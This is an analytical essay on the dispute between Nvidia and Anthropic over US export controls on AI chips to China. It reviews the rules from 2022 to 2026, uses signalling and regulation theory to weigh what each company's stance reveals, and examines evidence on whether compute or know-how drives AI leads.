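# What AI labs' and Nvidia's positions on chip export controls say about where AI leads come from

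## The dispute over selling AI chips to China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The restrictions are export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries or require a licence for it. American technology companies disagree about whether the controls work. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, wants to sell more of them in China. Anthropic, which builds AI models on such chips, wants the US government to keep the powerful ones out.

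Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended chip sales to China in written remarks for a closed-door interview with House members on 1 December 2026. He accepted that national security sets some limits on sales, but wrote that within them, "America is stronger when U.S. companies compete — and win" (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment for making them (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). In a September essay, Amodei argued that a package of measures against China's AI industry would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted this line to attack it in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted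 AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology, but also that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. So he is not asking to sell China everything Nvidia makes. The two men mostly disagree about selling China chips that are a step or more behind the best.

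Critics of each man point to his company's financial interests. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the same hearing that Huang had spent years boosting Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The expert Global Times interviewed attributed Amodei's proposals to commercial interest and fear of competition. Both companies do have money at stake, but each position also depends on claims about AI development that outsiders can check without determining anyone's motives.

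### What the chips do, and what a lead might rest on

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. During training, chips run a batch of text or other data through the model, measure how far the output is from the right one, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process with new batches for weeks or months. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition that can be done in parallel. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that AI chips differ from ordinary processors because they perform huge numbers of these calculations at once. Only a few companies can manufacture AI chips, and the special high-speed memory the chips need is also in short supply.

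Running a finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic. The chips must work through the model's parameters again for each word fragment it produces, so a service with hundreds of millions of users needs many chips. A model that works on long tasks uses more of them per request than one that answers in a sentence.

Compute means the computing power used to train and run AI models. It depends on the number of chips, their quality and how long they run. An H200, the Nvidia chip at the centre of the 2026 rules, performs roughly 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) operations a second at a precision common in training. A developer that runs 50,000 of them for 100 days and keeps them busy 40% of the time gets about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. With 25,000 chips, the same job takes 200 days. A shortage of chips therefore tends to delay a given model rather than rule it out, though the leading developer will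 keep advancing during the delay.

Know-how includes the algorithms, data preparation, training methods and engineering skill that let a developer get more capability out of the same chips. Effective compute is one way to combine compute and know-how. It is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently know-how turns it into capability. A developer with a quarter of the leader's compute and methods twice as efficient has half the leader's effective compute.

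A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The lag is the time between a leader and a follower reaching the same level of capability. For example, if an American model first passes a test in January and a Chinese model passes it in August, the lag on that test is seven months.

If America's lead in AI rests on compute, withholding chips from China preserves that lead and may lengthen it. Withholding them may do little if the lead rests on know-how, because a hardware embargo doesn't stop ideas from spreading through papers, people and the models themselves. The lead surely rests on both, and the two are linked, since researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which use compute. But the proportions matter greatly for policy, and Huang and Amodei cannot both be right about which policy follows from them.

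### The parties

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a reputation among some in the industry for wanting to shut down open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, denied in July 2026 that the company had lobbied for a ban, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*. He objected instead to selling chips to China. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also asked the government to keep advanced chips from China, though less consistently.

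Nvidia began in 1993 as a maker of graphics chips for computer games. It turned towards AI after researchers in Toronto used its chips in 2012 to train AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs AI chips under the name Ascend. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, mentions Huawei more than any other rival when he argues that Nvidia's absence from China leaves room for competitors.

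Chinese model developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released with open weights in July 2026, ranked above most of the American companies' models at the time, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of improper distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's stronger ones.

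The US Commerce Department writes the export controls and grants or refuses licences through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It is also supposed to promote American technology abroad, and its policy has swung between restricting exports and encouraging them.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The chip limits were based on how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that exchanged data slowly enough to comply. In October 2023, BIS announced a rule that stopped using data-exchange speed as a measure and restricted both products. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *More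 Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, described the rule's purpose as closing loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip weak enough to sell in China under the new limits.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. It would have sorted the world's countries into tiers with different licence terms, and controlled the trained parameters of some AI models as well as chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving buyers who accepted security conditions access to large clusters of chips. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, as most of the requirements were about to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

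In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. In July the administration reversed itself and promised licences, and in August it agreed with Nvidia that the government would take 15% of the revenue from those sales.

A larger concession followed in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay 25% of the proceeds to the United States. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H200 calculates more than six times as fast as the H20, but its memory is only about a fifth faster. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip runs a finished model, so the concession mattered most for training. The announcement excluded Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer.

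BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for chips of this class; now it would judge each application on its merits. The conditions are fairly strict. A seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, production for China may not take factory capacity away from American orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips over the internet. In November 2026, in the eleven days between Huang's resignation and his return as chief executive, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, even though it had the government's approval.

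All these rules dealt mainly with where a chip went and who received it. But a Chinese developer can train a model by remote access, renting time on chips it doesn't own in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and sending its data and instructions over the internet. Since November 2023 a seller has needed a licence to export advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, even when the buying office is in a third country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS repeated this requirement. But many operators treated it as lawful for Chinese companies to rent chips in data centres under non-Chinese ownership.

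BIS restricted renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

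The rule sets its threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 rates a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. That is small for frontier training, where a single site could already hold 100,000 chips in 2024. The rule adds linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work across them.

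Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of these older arrangements open to challenge. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. It makes an exception for American companies operating there. The rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, which the government stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

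The effects began at once. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. The paper also mentions a gap in the controls that lets Chinese companies legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

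What Chinese developers achieved between 2022 and 2026 is weak evidence about what a tight embargo would do, because the one they faced was partial. The limits changed several times, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening, and developers could rent abroad much of the hardware they could not import. Smugglers supplied more. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate he believed computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China.

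### The bills before Congress

BIS can rewrite its rules whenever an administration changes its mind, as happened with the H20 and H200 chips. Four bills would make parts of the policy harder to undo.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress, and wait out a review period, before it approves licences to sell sensitive chips to adversary nations.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips, so as to catch smuggling.
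- The MATCH Act would have the United States press its allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control the use of listed chips over the internet, where the November rule has to work through the shipment of the chips themselves.

The House passed the last of these in January 2026. The other three cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee with support from both parties, and by early September senators had put them into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress to remove them. Anthropic, which supports all three, left the council over the request.

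None of the four appears to have become law by early December. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, the Senate's version was still a committee draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 17 November, the former congressman Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, to pass the bill in a form that would not harm the AI chip industry. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues listed the MATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act among pending legislation.

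## What a company's policy position reveals about its beliefs

A policy position usually makes sense only if its holder has certain factual beliefs. These beliefs are the position's implicit claims, whether or not anyone states them. For example, someone who wants to keep chips out of China to preserve America's lead must believe that Chinese developers would do worse with fewer chips, because otherwise the policy would give up American sales without protecting that lead.

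Huang's position also rests on an unstated assumption, that compute matters to America's lead in AI, at least in the long run. According to ABC News, he argues that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own chip industry, and that America cannot cede leadership in AI infrastructure. A stronger Chinese chip industry threatens America's lead in AI only if chips matter a good deal to that lead.

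Beliefs don't settle a position by themselves. Two officials might agree that controls would set Chinese developers back a year and cost American companies billions in sales, and still disagree about the policy because one cares more about military power and the other about exports. A company's position also reflects what it stands to gain or lose. (A company has no mind of its own, so "what Nvidia believes" here means what the executives who set its policy believe.)

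A company's position is therefore evidence of its beliefs only to the extent that its aims and commercial interests don't explain it. On an earnings call in 2025, Huang complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". A chip company in that situation would probably oppose the controls whatever its executives thought of them. An AI lab also has a commercial interest in asking the government to restrict its Chinese competitors' supplies, so its position calls for the same caution.

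### What causes a lead and what a government can control

An official can consistently favour chip export controls while believing that know-how contributes more than chips to America's lead, because chips are the part of the lead a government can control. Suppose an American developer has twice the physical compute of a Chinese one and uses it five times as efficiently, giving it ten times the effective compute. Most of that gap comes from know-how, which can't be stopped at customs the way chips can. If export controls halve the Chinese developer's physical compute, the gap grows from ten times to twenty.

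Companies often want the state to hold back their competitors, but the economist George Stigler pointed out in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that there are some competitors the state can't restrain. Bus lines, for example, lose passengers to people who share cars, and no regulator can do much about that. So a bus company that lobbied only against rival bus lines might still consider car-sharing a serious threat.

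Opposition to the controls can also be misread. Someone might think that compute explains the whole of America's lead and still oppose the controls, because they expect China to get the computing power anyway through smuggling, remote access and its own chip factories.

Someone who supports chip controls need only believe that less compute would slow Chinese developers enough to justify the controls' drawbacks. They can believe this without thinking that compute explains most of the current lead. To find out whether Anthropic's executives hold that stronger view, we have to look at their arguments.

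### How far a position should move an outsider

Imagine an outsider who thinks it equally likely that a chip seller's executives privately consider the controls useless or effective. The seller then comes out against the controls. How much the outsider should learn from this depends on how likely the seller was to do so in each case. Say the probability is 0.98 if the executives think the controls useless and 0.90 if they think them effective. (These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative, not estimates for Nvidia.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that they think the controls useless is now

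0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.52.

The seller's opposition has moved the outsider from 50% to 52%, which is hardly anything.

The seller might instead admit in public that the controls have held Chinese developers back. Self-interest is a poor explanation for this admission, because it goes against the seller's interests. Suppose the seller would make it with probability 0.30 if its executives thought the controls were effective, and 0.05 if they thought the controls were useless but wanted to placate officials. The probability that they think the controls are effective then rises from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%.

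The admission is unlikely in both cases, but it is six times as likely in one as in the other, and that ratio determines how much an outsider can learn from it. For ordinary opposition, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90, the ratio is only about 1.09. Silence is also informative, because its probability is 0.10 if the seller's executives think the controls effective and 0.02 if they don't. If the seller stayed silent, the outsider should be about 83% confident that its executives think the controls effective.

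Repeating a position adds very little evidence. If a company gives ten speeches against the controls, the same interest explains all ten, so an outsider whose estimate started at 50% should end up close to 52%. Treating the speeches as ten independent pieces of evidence would wrongly raise the estimate to about 70%. Much the same applies when several companies that all sell chips oppose the controls.

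The executives' beliefs might be wrong. If their view of the controls is right 70% of the time, the outsider who was 86% sure after the admission that they hold the belief should be only about 64% sure that it's true. After ordinary opposition, he should be 51% sure that it's true. Executives can also be sincere but biased, since it's easier to believe things that are good for one's business.

Bad motives don't make a claim false. In September 2026, Amodei called on the leading labs to slow their improvement of AI models, and the heads of xAI and OpenAI voiced support. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, attributed this to a wish to keep their dominance of the market and pointed out that the same companies were still expanding their computing power and preparing new models. That is reasonable evidence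 about whether the executives meant what they said, but not about whether a slowdown would make AI safer.

### What interested experts can convey by talk alone

The probabilities above took the seller's behaviour as given. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what an expert with a stake in the listener's decision would choose to say if the listener knows about that stake. It finds that the expert, in effect, reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

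A small example shows why. Suppose the effectiveness of chip controls is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An AI lab knows the number, but the official who sets the controls doesn't. She wants their strictness to equal that number, while the lab wants it to be 0.1 higher. The official can't check what the lab tells her.

If she took the lab's figure at face value, the lab would add 0.1 to it. She would learn to subtract 0.1, the lab would add more, and so on. A precise figure therefore can't be credible.

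A rough report can still be credible. Suppose the lab reports "low" when the true value is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The official's best guess is the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the true value is exactly 0.3, the lab wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses. Below 0.3 it prefers the strictness that results from saying "low", and above 0.3 the strictness that results from saying "high", so it has no reason to lie.

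If the lab wanted the controls only 0.05 stricter than the official did, it could credibly distinguish three ranges. Once the difference reaches 0.25, it can't credibly distinguish any, and the official learns nothing from what it says. The same limits apply to a chip seller who wants looser controls. More generally, Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, the listener does better on average when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

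In the chip debate, this means an official can learn more from the company whose position she already leans towards (Anthropic for strict controls, Nvidia for exports) than from the one that might change her mind.

People seem to be somewhat more honest than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments in which subjects conveyed less information as their interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel expected, but consistently more than their model implies. Professional lobbyists may well be less candid than experimental subjects, but the result is still a reason not to treat everything an interested party says as uninformative.

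### Statements that cost the speaker something

Costly actions may be credible when talk isn't. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies employers who can't tell in advance which applicants are productive. Its central condition is that a signal must cost productive applicants less than unproductive ones to separate the two.

In his numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. A given amount of education costs the less productive group twice as much, say 1.5 against 0.75. If employers pay 2 to people with that education and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker would be left with 0.5 after paying for it, so he does better to skip it and take the wage of 1. A more productive worker is left with 1.25, so he gets the education. Employers can then tell the two groups apart. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same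 choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

A statement isn't informative about a company's beliefs merely because it was expensive. A large lobbying campaign costs the same whether or not executives believe its message, so it shows mainly that the policy is worth a lot to the company. A chip seller that endorses export controls gives up sales either way, but only executives who think the controls work can expect a gain in national security in return. They have more reason to endorse the controls than executives who doubt them, so an endorsement is some evidence of belief.

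We can't tell whether a company's position goes against its interests without a fairly complete account of what the company gains and loses. An AI lab that supports export controls may look principled because it risks antagonizing its chip supplier, but the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers.

Spence limited his model to people who, like job seekers, come to the market too rarely to build a reputation for accuracy. Nvidia and Anthropic deal with the same officials year after year, so a false statement can damage their credibility. This should make them more careful about claims that can later be checked, such as how many chips Huawei will produce next year. It gives them little reason to be careful about a claim like "America is stronger when U.S. companies compete", because no event would clearly refute it.

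### Companies that ask for regulation

Economists have long been sceptical of the common view that a company is being sincere when it asks for regulation of its own industry. Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He thought that companies often prefer rules that keep rivals out to cash subsidies, since new entrants would share the cash. They also want the state to hold back substitutes for their products, as butter producers did with margarine.

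One of Stigler's examples resembles the chip debate. The United States limited oil imports through quotas, and the usual justification was national defence. Stigler put the cost to Americans at $5 billion or more a year. He argued that if defence were the goal, a tariff would be more economical, because the Treasury would keep the money that the quotas gave to the oil industry.

A useful test is to compare the policy a company asks for with the policy its stated aim would recommend. A lab that mainly wanted protection from cheap competition would ask for restrictions on Chinese models in its own markets. Amodei denies that Anthropic lobbied for a ban on open-weight models. If this is accurate, it counts in the company's favour, since a ban would protect Anthropic more directly than chip controls do. But the suspicion that labs want protection from competition persists. Stokel-Walker (2026),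 in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the large American labs are raising the alarm about AI while losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

The details of a rule can reveal whose interests shaped it. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds, a difference that is hard to explain by a concern for road surfaces.

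Usually the evidence is more ambiguous. Stigler also found that states where railroads carried freight over short distances, and so faced more competition from trucks, set stricter weight limits. He took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, give another explanation that fits the same pattern. States with long freight hauls may have fewer people per square mile, in which case heavy trucks endanger fewer people and a looser limit makes sense.

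Carrigan and Coglianese also think Stigler overstated his thesis. Within a decade the government had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain if regulation is a barrier that industries acquire and keep. Their most relevant criticism for the chip debate is that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests without showing that one existed. A rule can serve both, so chip controls might enrich Anthropic and also make the United States safer.

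Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s, was surprised to find that some industry representatives feared losing costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains such cases by comparing them to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, which makes the laws respectable, and bootleggers support them because they sell more liquor when the legal sellers are shut.

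Chip controls have supporters of both kinds. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who has no AI models to sell, told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's edge over China. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also wants to keep that equipment from China. Yandle's theory helps explain how a rule gets enough support to pass. It doesn't show whether the rule works, because bootleggers' lobbying to close the bars doesn't affect whether closing them reduces drinking.

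In Yandle's story the moral and commercial supporters are different people, but one person at an AI lab can sincerely fear Chinese AI and also own shares in the lab. Both are reasons to support the controls, so that person's support can't show how much each motive contributes.

### Interested parties often know the most

A reasonable objection to discounting what Nvidia and Anthropic say is that outsiders who ignore both companies will mostly be relying on people who know less. Nvidia knows better than almost anyone what its Chinese customers want to buy, and Anthropic knows how much compute its own models took to train.

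A company's conclusions should be treated differently from the facts it offers to support them. Economic theory makes a similar distinction. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most models of direct communication into two groups. In one, which includes Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener can't verify what the speaker says. In the other, the speaker can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can check any claim.

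Huang's financial interest in selling chips to China is a good reason to give little weight to his conclusion that the sales make America stronger. But if he supports it with figures on Huawei's output that independent analysts can confirm, those figures deserve as much weight as they would from anyone else. The same is true if Anthropic publishes a measurement of the lag between American and Chinese models that others can repeat.

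Nvidia can still be selective without saying anything false, by mentioning only the tests on which Chinese models do well. If outsiders know that a company has a figure and could easily publish it but hasn't, they may suspect that the figure is unfavourable. But companies also keep figures secret to protect their business, so the suspicion shouldn't be too strong.

Interested parties are more useful as sources when two of them are well informed and want opposite things. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the general problem of making decisions based on such sources. In the chip debate, Nvidia and Anthropic each have a reason to look for evidence that the other leaves out. This works less well where their interests coincide. Both companies benefit when customers and investors think that powerful AI will be enormously valuable, so neither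 has much reason to publicise evidence that it won't be.

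## Anthropic's argument that computing power decides who leads

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model and seemed far cheaper to train. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and some commentators took R1 as a sign that export controls had failed. About a week after the release, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become more important. Anthropic's later documents mostly repeat the essay's reasoning with newer figures.

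The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers get better models by using more compute.
2. When better methods make training cheaper, developers spend the savings on still better models, so they need as many chips as before, or more.
3. China cannot make enough good AI chips in the years that matter.
4. The United States and its allies can keep most foreign chips out of China.
5. Therefore export controls preserve America's lead and may widen it.

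### The argument in Anthropic's own words

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training compute and its performance. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so halving a developer's budget would lower its model's score by about 6 points.

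Better methods let a developer reach the same score for less money. In Amodei's example, doubling efficiency cuts the cost of solving 40% of the tasks from $10 million to $5 million. He guessed that methods were improving fast enough to cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. But he argued that developers spend the savings on bigger training runs because smarter models are so valuable.

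He used the fourfold figure to explain why DeepSeek's success was no surprise. R1 was built on an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, which Amodei compared with American models about a year older. A year of normal progress would cut V3's training cost to about a quarter of theirs. He also judged V3 weaker than those models, a gap he put at about a factor of two in compute. So V3 would have been on trend if it had cost one-eighth as much to train as they did.

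Amodei then predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. Unless China got them too, America and its allies would have this technology alone, at least for a time, and might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI systems can help build better AI systems. He thought smugglers could bring tens of thousands of chips into China but probably not a million, since a trade worth tens of billions of dollars is hard to hide.

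Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made this argument to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) listed energy, talent and compute as the resources that decide who leads, and said that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". He said American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and in far greater supply. He called access to chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

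Those two phrases make different claims. Chips could be the most significant *controllable* factor even if know-how explained most of the lead. But if China lags only on compute, its developers have no serious deficit in know-how, so compute must explain nearly all of the lead. Chhabra's own evidence doesn't fit this second claim well. He quoted China's leader, Xi Jinping, admitting to a shortage of "basic theory and key core technologies", and treated this as an admission about chips, though "basic theory" sounds at least as much like know-how.

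Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reports that Amodei, speaking in Davos in January 2026 as the US government moved to allow H200 sales, said shipping such chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison shows how strongly he feels but doesn't add to the argument.

Amodei made the boldest version of this argument in July 2026. In a statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that China has limited capacity to produce chips and therefore, because of the scaling laws, "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". It would be easier to defend the claim that China probably won't. Scaling laws alone don't show that it can't, because they hold only when all else is equal, as his 2025 essay points out. A developer with a tenth of the compute would still pull ahead if its methods were more than ten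 times as efficient. National totals can also mislead, because American chips are divided among several competing labs and their customers, and a government that cared enough could gather much of its country's compute for a single training run.

### How much progress comes from compute

The most direct test of the first premise comes from MIT's FutureTech research group. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's estimated training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The paper fits an equation that splits each score into four parts: the model's compute, methods the whole field had learned by the model's release date, the developer's own know-how, and a remainder specific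 to the model.

The equation uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of questions a model gets right after a correction for guessing. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise p from 50% to about 69%.

Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and differences between companies explained about 14%. Compute mattered much more at the frontier. The top score rose from 30% in the early part of the sample, for Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 85% in the last part, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute added 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and company know-how 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its size and maker, which subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. They think no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to it.

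This supports Anthropic's argument, but the frontier figure is probably too high. It rests on two models whose training compute differs by a factor of about 5,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, or less than 60-fold over the whole period of the study. The discrepancy arises partly because Llama 2 was not at the frontier in 2023, as OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 that March. In the study's equation, a 60-fold increase in compute adds about 1.4 to the log-odds. Compute would then still have contributed more than shared methods, but only twice as much.

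The study has other weaknesses. Companies like OpenAI don't publish their training compute, so the study uses outside estimates for their models. Compute remained the main driver when the researchers excluded those estimates. The sample also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data don't capture the compute this takes. When the researchers added the ten reasoning models available, frontier progress appeared to depend less on scale.

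The study also cannot settle whether China lags only on compute. Its coefficients imply that OpenAI uses compute about ten times as efficiently as a typical small developer and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently, which would be a large American advantage in know-how. But the margin of error on the OpenAI estimate is so wide that the company might have no advantage over small developers.

Know-how clearly matters a lot below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold during the period, and shared methods and company know-how contributed about equally to the drop.

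### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

A developer with too few chips might hope to compensate with better methods. How well this works depends on whether those methods save as much in a small training run as in a large one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated this by training small language models with and without various improvements. They began with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. The later refinements they tested, such as better ways of encoding word order, together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and the reduction was about the same at every model size they tried.

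The Transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with scale. The researchers compared the Transformer with the design it replaced, the LSTM, which reads text one word fragment at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the size of training runs in 2023 and estimated that all the improvements together had made training 3,360 times as efficient. Two changes accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to Transformers, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Both increase efficiency more in larger runs.

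An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had fitted statistical models to published results and found this kind of dependence on scale negligible. The newer work has the advantage of controlled experiments, but its largest model had 29 million parameters. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI, says that the experiments lend weight to scale dependence but calls the empirical evidence shaky. Applying the results to recent scales requires extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

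If the result holds, it helps Anthropic's case. Anthropic argued in its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, that better algorithms depend on compute and multiply its effect, but can't replace it. A Chinese lab that learned every American method would gain less from them with fewer chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until the developer has the compute to use them.

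But American and Chinese labs have both used the Transformer for years, so it can't explain the present gap between them. The important question now is whether the next improvements will also favour large runs, and we can't learn that from an experiment that covers methods only up to 2023.

Some of the important improvements may come from data rather than algorithms. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han combined public recipes for building models with public collections of training text, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Filtering text well takes skill and some compute but not a frontier-sized cluster, which is encouraging for developers short of chips. However, Patel and Han warn that their models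 were tiny and that careful filtering may matter less for large ones. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

Compute matters for discovering new methods too. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Sanderson and colleagues, says export controls could slow AI development considerably if new algorithms need a lot of compute, and much less if they don't. Based on a literature review and some small experiments, the same team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances did need a lot of compute to develop and test.

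### Do developers spend the savings?

The second premise is well supported. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while training was rapidly becoming more efficient. Better methods raise the return on a large training run, so labs do larger ones. They also make AI cheaper to use, so customers buy more of it.

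Economists call this a rebound effect, and it doesn't always happen. When cars became more fuel-efficient, drivers mostly saved money. American spending on computers grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000 while prices collapsed, but the share then fell, perhaps because people had most of the computers they wanted. The same could happen to AI if customers became satisfied with the models they had, though there was little sign of this by late 2026.

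However, the premise describes companies trying to build the best model. A follower who only wants to reach a fixed level of capability needs fewer chips every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Ho's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such figures for training, including Amodei's fourfold estimate, are misleading.

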